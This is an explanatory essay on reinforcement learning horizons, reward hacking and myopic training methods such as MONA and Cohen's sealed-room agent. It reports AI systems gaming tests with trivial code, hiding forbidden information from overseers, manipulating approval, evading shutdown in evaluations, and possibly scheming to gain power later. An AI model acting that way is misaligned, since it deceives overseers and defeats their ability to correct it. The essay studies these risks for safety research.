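Alex Turner, who proved the theorems on optimal policies and power with his colleagues, argues against the common assumption that an agent trained with rewards will want reward (*Reward is not the optimization target*, 2022). He gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to this behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never reinforced choosing actions for the button's sake.

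One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so those agents will want reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would imply that people want above all to spread their genes, since evolution selected for that. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as obtaining reward.

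In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the coincidence will not last. Unless the reward matches task completion perfectly, a policy of choosing the actions with the highest expected reward will outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a system trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by predicting what the raters will score most highly.

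Steven Byrnes prefers a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion coincide early in training, the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that wants the task completed might later avoid exploring actions that would teach it to prefer reward. Christiano's argument seems stronger when reward and task completion differ in small ways and often, because the agent can hardly avoid encountering those differences. Byrnes's argument is more plausible for rare and obvious opportunities to get reward without completing the task, such as taking control of the button.

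Neither side's argument implies that the agent's horizon is short. Turner expects the reinforced computations to steer the robot towards futures in which the rubbish has been put away. Such a preference could extend beyond the episode, because the floor stays clean after the episode and its reward end. An agent that wanted reward might also want it in later episodes. If Turner is right, the designer can't infer the agent's goal horizon from the reward function.

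In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy without an explicit model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about his essay, refers to an argument by the writer gwern that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is so.

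The disagreement matters most for *model-based* agents, which use a world model to predict the results of their actions. Some also have a learned reward model that scores those results. Such an agent chooses actions for their predicted reward because its programmers built it to, and they also set how many steps it simulates. It may still aim at something other than the real reward, because the learned reward model can be wrong. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better world model then only makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

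Turner also considers algorithms that are guaranteed to find the best policy. *Value iteration*, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. Given enough repetitions, a very large reward on the other side of the world will affect what the agent does here. Turner objects that such guarantees require the agent to explore far more than a real agent could, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

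Language models fit neither category neatly. GRPO is a model-free algorithm, but the network it trains has already learned a great deal about the world from text, including what rewards are and how developers use them. Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed this case. The case weakens his argument about the button, because the network may already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce. "Model-free" describes how an algorithm trains a network, so the network may still have a world model and be able to plan.

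### A network that learned to plan

There is good evidence that a model-free algorithm can produce internal lookahead in a small network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid of 64 squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no explicit world model or search procedure. Its memory is laid out in the same grid as the board, and it updates this memory three times before each move.

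The network received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for completing the puzzle. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The discount factor was γ = 0.97, so the final reward of 10 was discounted to only about 2.2 for an action 50 steps earlier. Training processed 20 steps at a time, and rewards after those steps could affect how an action was reinforced only through the network's value function. An episode lasted at most about 120 steps. After 250 million steps of training, the network solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles.

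Bush and colleagues first applied linear probes to the network's memory to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it later in the episode, and in which direction. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, probes of a small patch of memory in the middle layer scored at least 0.93 for every direction, while probes of the same patch of the board scored at most 0.42.

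As these predictions developed, the network seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles it first represented an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate and it solved more of the difficult puzzles. During training, this benefit from extra time appeared together with the representations of future moves.

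Finally, they tested whether the plans affected what the network did. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, then altered the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and point to the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent, the network took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random alterations of a similar size produced this result in 28 to 34 per cent of cases. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent for the targeted alterations and 4 to 32 per cent for the random ones.

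These interventions are strong evidence of something more than habit, because changing the network's representation of its future moves changed what it did throughout the puzzle. The evidence that it compares plans by their consequences is weaker, since it comes mostly from individual examples. The study doesn't show that the network is concerned with anything beyond the puzzle, which ends as soon as every box is on a target. Because the study didn't compare reward horizons, it can't show how long a horizon the network needed in training to learn to plan.

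The network's design probably helped, since a grid-shaped memory suits a puzzle on a grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They mention that Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of lookahead in a chess-playing network but did not investigate whether it could plan more generally.

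### Instrumental answers from language models

The evidence from language models concerns what they write or do, and it is mixed. Ngo and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2023), who found that in text-based games set in social situations, language models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. They also cite Perez and colleagues, who found that models with more reinforcement learning expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

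Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found a different pattern when they followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion weights, through its training. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 versions from different points in this process on the same 76 scenarios.

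The scenarios come from InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues (2025) created to study whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions. In one, the model manages a five-day project and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

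| Point in training | Share of answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The fall from 25.0 to 11.8 per cent is probably real. Between those two versions, 13 scenarios stopped producing an instrumental answer and 3 started producing one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The share also fell in a version of the model with 32 billion weights, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

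The rise during reinforcement learning is less certain. Much of the increase came earlier, when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers. The figure at step 200 is also well above the 34.2 and 38.2 per cent for the versions tested just before and after it. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final version.

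The later fall in scores may also be misleading. Alparslan and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of space before describing what they would do, which could have lowered their scores without any change in their behaviour.

Even if the fall is entirely real, it doesn't show that long-horizon rewards are harmless. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers in maths and programming give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. In a social game, power may well help a player score. The contrast with Pan and colleagues' results could therefore reflect what the training rewarded rather than how far ahead the rewards were.

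The length of an answer is also a poor guide to horizon. A model that writes thousands of tokens and gets one reward at the end has an optimisation horizon thousands of actions long. But if it is solving a maths problem, those actions change nothing outside its answer, so training gives it practice in long reasoning and hardly any in changing its surroundings for later benefit. Booking flights or running servers could give it that practice in far fewer actions.

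### Separating the horizon from everything else

The stages of OLMo's training differ in their data, rewards and algorithms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of horizon. To isolate it, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same outcome rewards, and change only how far back training passes credit. The tasks would need to offer an optional instrumental action, such as spending the first few steps obtaining extra permissions that are useful only near the end. If the copies with the longer optimisation horizon obtained the permissions more often, the horizon would be the likely cause. Experiments on myopic training make roughly this kind of comparison.

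In such an experiment, a model trained with a short optimisation horizon would probably be less capable at long tasks, so it might leave the permissions alone only because it had never learned what they were for. Researchers could check this by asking the model what the permissions would allow it to do. If it can explain their advantages and still doesn't obtain them, ignorance is not the reason. Researchers could also make the permissions useless after training. A model that still obtained them would be acting at least partly from habit.

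Reports of misbehaviour by agents that run for hours or days can't replace this experiment. Agents given long tasks tend to be more capable and have more tools, and they take more actions. If every action had a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, an agent would have a 1 per cent chance of causing harm in ten actions and a 63 per cent chance in a thousand. Long-running agents would then cause many more incidents even if they looked no further ahead than other agents.

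Running the same long task many times and comparing the failures would help distinguish an agent that loses track of its task from one that steers towards an outcome. The first might buy too many servers in one run, too few in the next, and forget about them in a third. An agent that buys too many in every run, and finds new ways to do so when someone blocks the old ones, is more likely to be steering towards an outcome. Consistency alone is weaker evidence, because the agent that kept collecting useless keys in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues was also very consistent, and if it acted from habit, it didn't need to look ahead.

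## Withholding the horizon: short episodes and myopic optimisation

If rewards for distant results can teach an agent to pursue them, a developer might try to prevent this by counting only near-term rewards. The developer could end each episode early, set the discount factor γ to 0, or let the agent complete long tasks without crediting earlier steps for later rewards. All three methods can be called "myopic", but they work differently.

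| Intervention | What the agent experiences in training | What counts towards an early action |
|---|---|---|
| Ending episodes early | Only the start of a long task | Rewards before the cut, plus any value the learner adds for what would have followed |
| Setting γ to 0 | The whole task | Only the action's immediate reward |
| Stopping credit between steps | The whole task | All rewards within the same step |

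In the coin-and-key example, an agent whose episodes always start at the beginning and end after one action never finds out what is in the box. An agent trained with γ = 0, or with no credit passed between steps, may open the box many times in training, but the reward of 3 never counts in favour of taking the key.

Setting γ to 0 and stopping credit between steps are equivalent if each step is a single action. But for a language model, one step might be a reply of a thousand tokens. Setting γ to 0 for every token would stop the model from learning to choose the first words of a sentence to set up its ending. If the developer stops credit only between replies, training still shapes each reply as a whole, but doesn't reward it for its effects on later replies.

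### Time limits that leave the horizon long

Developers often end episodes after a fixed number of steps just so that the agent starts afresh and meets more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from tasks where the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a convenience, they recommend *bootstrapping* at the cut-off, which means adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed. When k steps remain before the cut-off, the value of a state is then the expected value of

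r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV,

where V is the estimated value of the state in which the episode stops. A planner does the same calculation when it ends a short search in a value function.

Suppose that every episode in the coin-and-key example lasts one step, but that some episodes start in front of the box and others start with the key in hand. With γ = 0.9, the agent learns from the first kind that standing in front of the box with the key is worth 3. Bootstrapping passes this value back through the other episodes, so the value of taking the key is again 2.43. The agent therefore takes the key for a reward two steps later, although no episode was long enough to include both. Without bootstrapping, taking the key would be worth 0 and the agent would take the coin.

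Pardo and colleagues found this effect in a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the limit as the end of the task, and was given the time remaining, went to the nearest reward if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to always head for the reward of 50.

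They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps. With bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, 5,000 times as long as a training episode. The robot could hop for that long by repeating one good movement, so this doesn't show that it looked a million steps ahead. The grid is better evidence about horizon because the agent there passed up a nearer reward for a larger one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved the training of simulated walking robots, and that developers often overlook or don't document how they handle these limits.

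An agent behaves very differently when the time limit is part of the task. When Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot to maximise its reward within 300 steps and told it how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained it some distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward.

Agents with a real limit may also take more risks as it approaches. In another of their tasks, a car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit. Waiting has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, but also a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. If the car is one place from the exit and has one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved. This succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for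 overtaking at both steps.

A short episode with a real limit therefore removes the agent's reasons both to prepare for what comes afterwards and to avoid causing later damage. You can't tell from an episode's length whether its limit is real. The Sokoban network described earlier, for example, learned from 20 steps at a time, but its value function carried information about later rewards back into each segment. GRPO has no value function, so the end of an attempt is a real limit unless the score itself reflects what is likely to happen later.

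### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

An agent with a truly limited planning horizon can still take any instrumental action that pays off within it. If an episode lasts a day and the agent has internet access, it might be able to break into the computer that records its rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) therefore combines a short horizon with isolation. Its theoretical agent would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, but would have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

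The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions only to maximise the total reward in the current episode. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. Anything the agent causes outside the room therefore happens too late to affect that episode's rewards.

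Neither condition would be enough alone. If an isolated agent cared about later episodes, it could try to persuade the operator to leave the room and arrange for it to receive maximum reward from then on. If an agent cared only about the current episode but could act outside the room, it could try to seize control of its rewards before the episode ended.

The two conditions together still leave a gap, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But an agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the stored rewards.

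To make the agent favour harmless world models, Cohen and colleagues penalise models for the memory they need during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra units make the starting weight about a thousand times smaller. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks how outside events could affect the current rewards. Given that assumption, they prove that the agent will eventually use only models in which it can't affect its current rewards through the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

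The proof covers only the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run.

The agent would still have reasons to manipulate the operator. It would benefit from giving a convincing answer even if the answer was wrong, and it might try to get high rewards by threatening to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would be weak, because the agent could carry them out only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving. The isolation requirement is a greater obstacle for practical systems, since an agent that browses the web or sends messages while it works is already acting outside the room.

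### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It can take several steps, as when a student steals an exam paper on Monday and benefits from it on Friday. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes the incentive for such schemes without isolating the agent.

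Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return, which includes the discounted rewards from later steps. Purely myopic optimisation sets γ to 0 and so counts only r(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. MONA instead looks for the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The added term A is an *approval reward*. It represents an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without waiting to see its results. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a rule written in advance.

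In the coin-and-key example, an agent trained purely myopically takes the coin. If an overseer awards 1.5 for taking the key, an agent trained with MONA takes the key instead, because the coin gives only 1. The overseer may also have to reward the agent for walking to the box, since this brings no immediate reward. Opening the box needs no approval because it gives 3 at once. The agent thus relies on the overseer's foresight to complete a three-step plan, although training never passes credit from the box back to the key.

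The overseer can also withhold approval. Suppose the key also opens a cupboard containing a switch that makes the scoring system record a reward of 100. In ordinary training, an agent that had found the switch a few times would learn to take the key to reach the switch. Under MONA, the 100 would reinforce flipping the switch, but not the earlier steps of taking the key and going to the cupboard. As long as the overseer gives more approval for going to the box than to the cupboard, the agent learns to go to the box. If it came across the open cupboard by chance, however, it would still have an incentive to flip the switch.

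Good approval can fully make up for the short optimisation horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval for each action equals the discounted reward the best policy would go on to obtain. For the key, this approval would be 2.43 at γ = 0.9. If the approval instead equals what a particular expert would go on to obtain, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and concern performance on the environment's own reward, which may itself be flawed.

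### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with a *causal influence diagram*, which has arrows from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is optimising.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on, and each state affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current action count. According to Theorem 3.1, the agent then has a control incentive over its action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. In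 the coin-and-key example, the agent has an incentive to hold the key, because that wins approval, but at that step it has no incentive to make sure the box opens.

The agent still has an incentive to control approval, so it might benefit from misleading the overseer about what its action will lead to. The theorem also depends on the diagram being correct, particularly in having no arrow from later states to approval. If the overseer waited to see whether the box opened before rewarding the agent for taking the key, there would be such an arrow, and the agent would again have an incentive to control what happened to the box.

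The result is about what the training objective favours, so it doesn't establish what goals a trained network will have. Cohen and colleagues similarly warned that, although the causal diagram for their sealed room looked safe, an agent with a mistaken theory of its rewards might still try to affect the outside world.

### Three experiments that change the optimisation horizon

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. They kept the model, tasks and rewards the same and changed only how far back training credited earlier actions for later rewards.

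In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have improved it little.

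With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out in that order. It then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote programs that always returned the same answer. The model trained with MONA wrote a working program for the sorting problem. It earned less reward on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

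Models trained with either method tried multi-step reward hacking during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it. The MONA models also wrote better programs, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain why they avoided reward hacking. Judging each step separately is not enough to prevent the hacking. Both methods scored the tests the same way, but ordinary training also counted the program's score towards the reward for writing the tests, so the model could earn more by making them easy.

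In the second setting, the same language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. It learned to hide forbidden information in its summaries with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

Both of these tasks had only two steps. To study longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can earn almost twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01. For the approval reward, the researchers used the value function of an agent that pushed in only one box.

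The researchers then calculated what agents would do with optimisation horizons from 1 to 50 steps. With a horizon of one step, which corresponds to MONA, the agent learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, reward hacking appeared and became more common. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without reward hacking. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, reward hacking began only at longer horizons.

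The result on the grid follows partly from arithmetic. An agent that counts rewards over the next five steps has no reason to prefer a scheme whose reward comes only after ten, unless something else about the scheme also looks good. The programming experiment is better evidence of what happens when a large network learns from experience, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for tasks with hundreds of steps.

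MONA can remove cheating that an agent has already learned, as well as stop an agent from discovering a way to cheat. A further test on the grid started with a neural network that always cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating and taught the network the intended behaviour, in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

A longer optimisation horizon doesn't always increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step example in which an agent with a one-step horizon chooses a path worth 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon chooses one worth −91. A short-sighted agent could also take the first step of a long scheme by accident, because that step looked good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such schemes.

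The researchers also tested pairs of agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they always went back to bidding against each other, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, so the test gives little evidence either way.

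### When approval depends on results

Basing approval on what happens next is an obvious way to improve it, but this can bring back reward hacking. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each summary, and used the score for its decision as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy's decisions, even though the optimisation horizon was still one step.

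The approval now depended on a later event that the summary could affect, so the model had an incentive to control that event. This restricts how developers can use MONA, because finishing a task automatically and scoring the result is a convenient way to judge individual steps.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to judge an agent's actions. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action if they predict it would help them finish the task themselves. This also restricts the agent most, because it can learn only steps that the overseer would know how to use. A less restrictive overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent itself continues. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, since people can recognise a good plan more easily than they can produce one. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task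 and uses the actual reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Better forecasts can also reintroduce the problem. Suppose an overseer bases approval on the price in a prediction market, where people bet on how much reward the agent will eventually get. Traders who notice that an action sets up later cheating would expect a high reward, and the price would rise. The overseer would then reward the action without knowing what it was for.

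Approval in the grid experiment was nearly ideal because the researchers could calculate it from an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from learned overseers in the same game. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two.

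| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they confirm what the original runs found but do not independently replicate it. The result for the learned overseer comes from a pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath ran most of the pilot configurations only once.

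The absence of reward hacking in the pilot is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because an agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce either better performance or renewed reward hacking.

### What myopic optimisation leaves open

MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem, and a chatbot could tell users what they wanted to hear. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual actions.

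If one step covers a whole day's work, the agent could carry out an elaborate scheme within it, and training would reward the scheme as a single action. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in a single step. Nobody knows how small that would be for a very capable agent.

MONA also prevents agents from learning some good strategies that overseers don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a mistake to experts but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so MONA might never have taught it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward might be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or a way of cheating.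 Farquhar and colleagues accept a possible loss of performance to reduce that risk, but they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't show that a model lacks the disposition to do it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could engage in multi-step reward hacking that MONA did not encourage, for example because of a character it had acquired in other training, and they cite Ngo's objections to myopic training. The network that stopped cheating on the grid shows that MONA can remove a disposition when acting on it lowers the immediate reward and approval. But suppose a language model had learned from human text to prepare for its long-term future, and did so only when this lowered neither its immediate reward nor its approval. MONA would neither encourage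 nor discourage that behaviour.

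## How long-horizon behaviour can return under short-horizon training

Training that credits only near-term rewards may still produce a system that acts for distant outcomes. Sometimes another part of the training process responds to later results without the designer realising it. In other cases the whole process is short-horizon, and the system's longer horizon comes from the training data or from the way the network generalises.

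*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, which is whatever unit the developer calls an episode, from the *incentivised episode*, which is the period over which an action's consequences can affect how training changes the model. If a training run lasts six months, the incentivised episode can't be longer than that, but it could be much longer than an intuitive episode such as a single game or conversation. Carlsmith calls a goal a beyond-episode goal only if it extends past the incentivised episode.

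### Selection across episodes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their later results by changing the situations they will face. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step.

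| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the present step, but always defecting averages −0.5 per step, while always cooperating averages 0. An agent that weighs the next step with a discount factor γ above 0.5 should therefore cooperate. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0 using an ordinary policy gradient, and the agents almost always learned to defect.

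The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. It trains many agents side by side and, every T steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged by their reward on the last step. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still used γ = 0. Frequent replacement made cooperation more common. In a similar test, a predictor also learned to give a worse forecast of one number because this made another number easier to predict at the next step.

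To find the cause, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over T steps. The agent then cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon in the outer loop can be enough to produce cooperation. Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it tends to have a high reward when selection happens.

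One agent cooperated without an outer loop. It used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It was trained with γ = 0 and chose its action at random one time in ten. In three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly. From the second defection onwards it gets −0.5, so the estimate falls and it goes back to cooperating. The agent attributes the effect of its previous move to its current one, and so happens to behave like an agent with a longer horizon, though it never learns that cooperating increases later reward.

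The outer loops lengthen the optimisation horizon. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that a recommender with an outer loop predicted clicks more accurately than one without, but also changed its users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it changed both more than an equally accurate recommender without an outer loop.

The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another learner got the benefit of its actions. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly the ordinary level, except in small populations with frequent replacement, where it could still reach 20 per cent. The method did not work well for the news recommender.

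Developers who compare training runs and keep the best model are also running a kind of outer loop. Carlsmith thinks this selection is generally too weak, compared with gradient descent, to matter much. Choosing the best of a thousand models provides only about ten bits of information. That could favour a tendency some of the models already have, but it probably couldn't create a complicated one. Population-based training is a stronger case because it repeatedly copies the best models' weights during a single run.

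### Approval that already contains the future

In MONA, an overseer judges what each action will lead to, so training never has to pass credit back from distant rewards. Ngo objected to this general idea in 2020, before MONA. If the overseer approves of actions for their long-term effects, a network can score well by predicting those effects itself and choosing the action with the best predicted effects. Training could then favour the same kind of planning that ordinary reinforcement learning favours.

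He supports this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the total score, including approval, for taking action a in state s. There is always a reward function for which M is exactly the value that a far-sighted agent would assign to each action:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the coin-and-key example with γ = 0.9 and ideal approval, taking the key scores 2.43, walking to the box 2.7 and opening it 3. The formula converts these into rewards of 0, 0 and 3, which are the original rewards. For every myopic training scheme, some ordinary training scheme has the same best policy.

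The equivalence is correct, but there is a good reply in MONA's defence. In the cupboard example, a switch records a reward of 100. If the overseer gives no approval for going to the cupboard, the formula gives that step a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 100 = −90, which exactly cancels what a far-sighted agent would gain from the switch. The equivalent reward function therefore includes the overseer's judgement and differs from the flawed reward that the developer wrote.

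Ngo also argues that a system could manipulate an overseer through the overseer's forecasts. He imagines a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If the rest contains persuasive propaganda, the overseer reads it in the forecast, is swayed a little, and scores the first paragraph more highly. Ngo thinks an overseer whose forecasts were too vague to be manipulated this way would also be unable to train a model for difficult work, such as designing a rocket, where the choice of a bolt matters only months later.

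This second argument is a real concern if the overseer forecasts by simulating what the agent will do. The loan experiment described earlier showed something similar when approval came from a copy of the model finishing the task. The argument is less convincing when an overseer can tell that a step is sensible without foreseeing all the details.

Approval based on an action's predicted long-term effects may well lengthen the lookahead horizon. The goal horizon grows only if the network's goals come to include the outcomes themselves, and not just the approval. Carlsmith considers a developer who rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase a company's profit years later. If the developer judges well and is hard to fool, a model that pursues long-term profit might score best, because it spends no effort modelling the developer. He also notes that forecasts are noisy. A developer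 might correctly predict that the company will prosper but fail to predict that it will do a lot of harm along the way, and so be unable to tell which of several long-term goals the model has learned.

### Goals without an end date

Suppose a developer rewards a system for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A system that wants to maximise its coins over all time may earn just as much reward as one that cares only about those ten minutes. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the goal without a time limit may also be simpler to represent. If the system learned that goal, its goal horizon would lengthen without changing the optimisation horizon.

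Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It could learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and nothing about the time limit requires that goal to end after five minutes. He adds that a model may not measure time by the calendar, and might instead learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens. If a user takes a week to reply, the same limit spans a week of events in the world.

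An important weakness of the simplicity argument is that a goal can be short-term without mentioning time. A model whose goal is to give an honest answer doesn't need a deadline, because the goal concerns only the answer itself. The argument also does little to show which deadlines are hard to learn. Carlsmith sees no clear reason why "five minutes" should be simpler than "a month". He suspects that month-long episodes would make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since a model trained on them would have more practice in thinking about the future, but he finds part of this intuition hard to justify.

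Training can also work against long-term goals. A model given five minutes to solve a problem loses reward if it spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. Developers can also give the model chances to trade coins now for more coins later, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to help most before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might decline the trade to protect its long-term goal.

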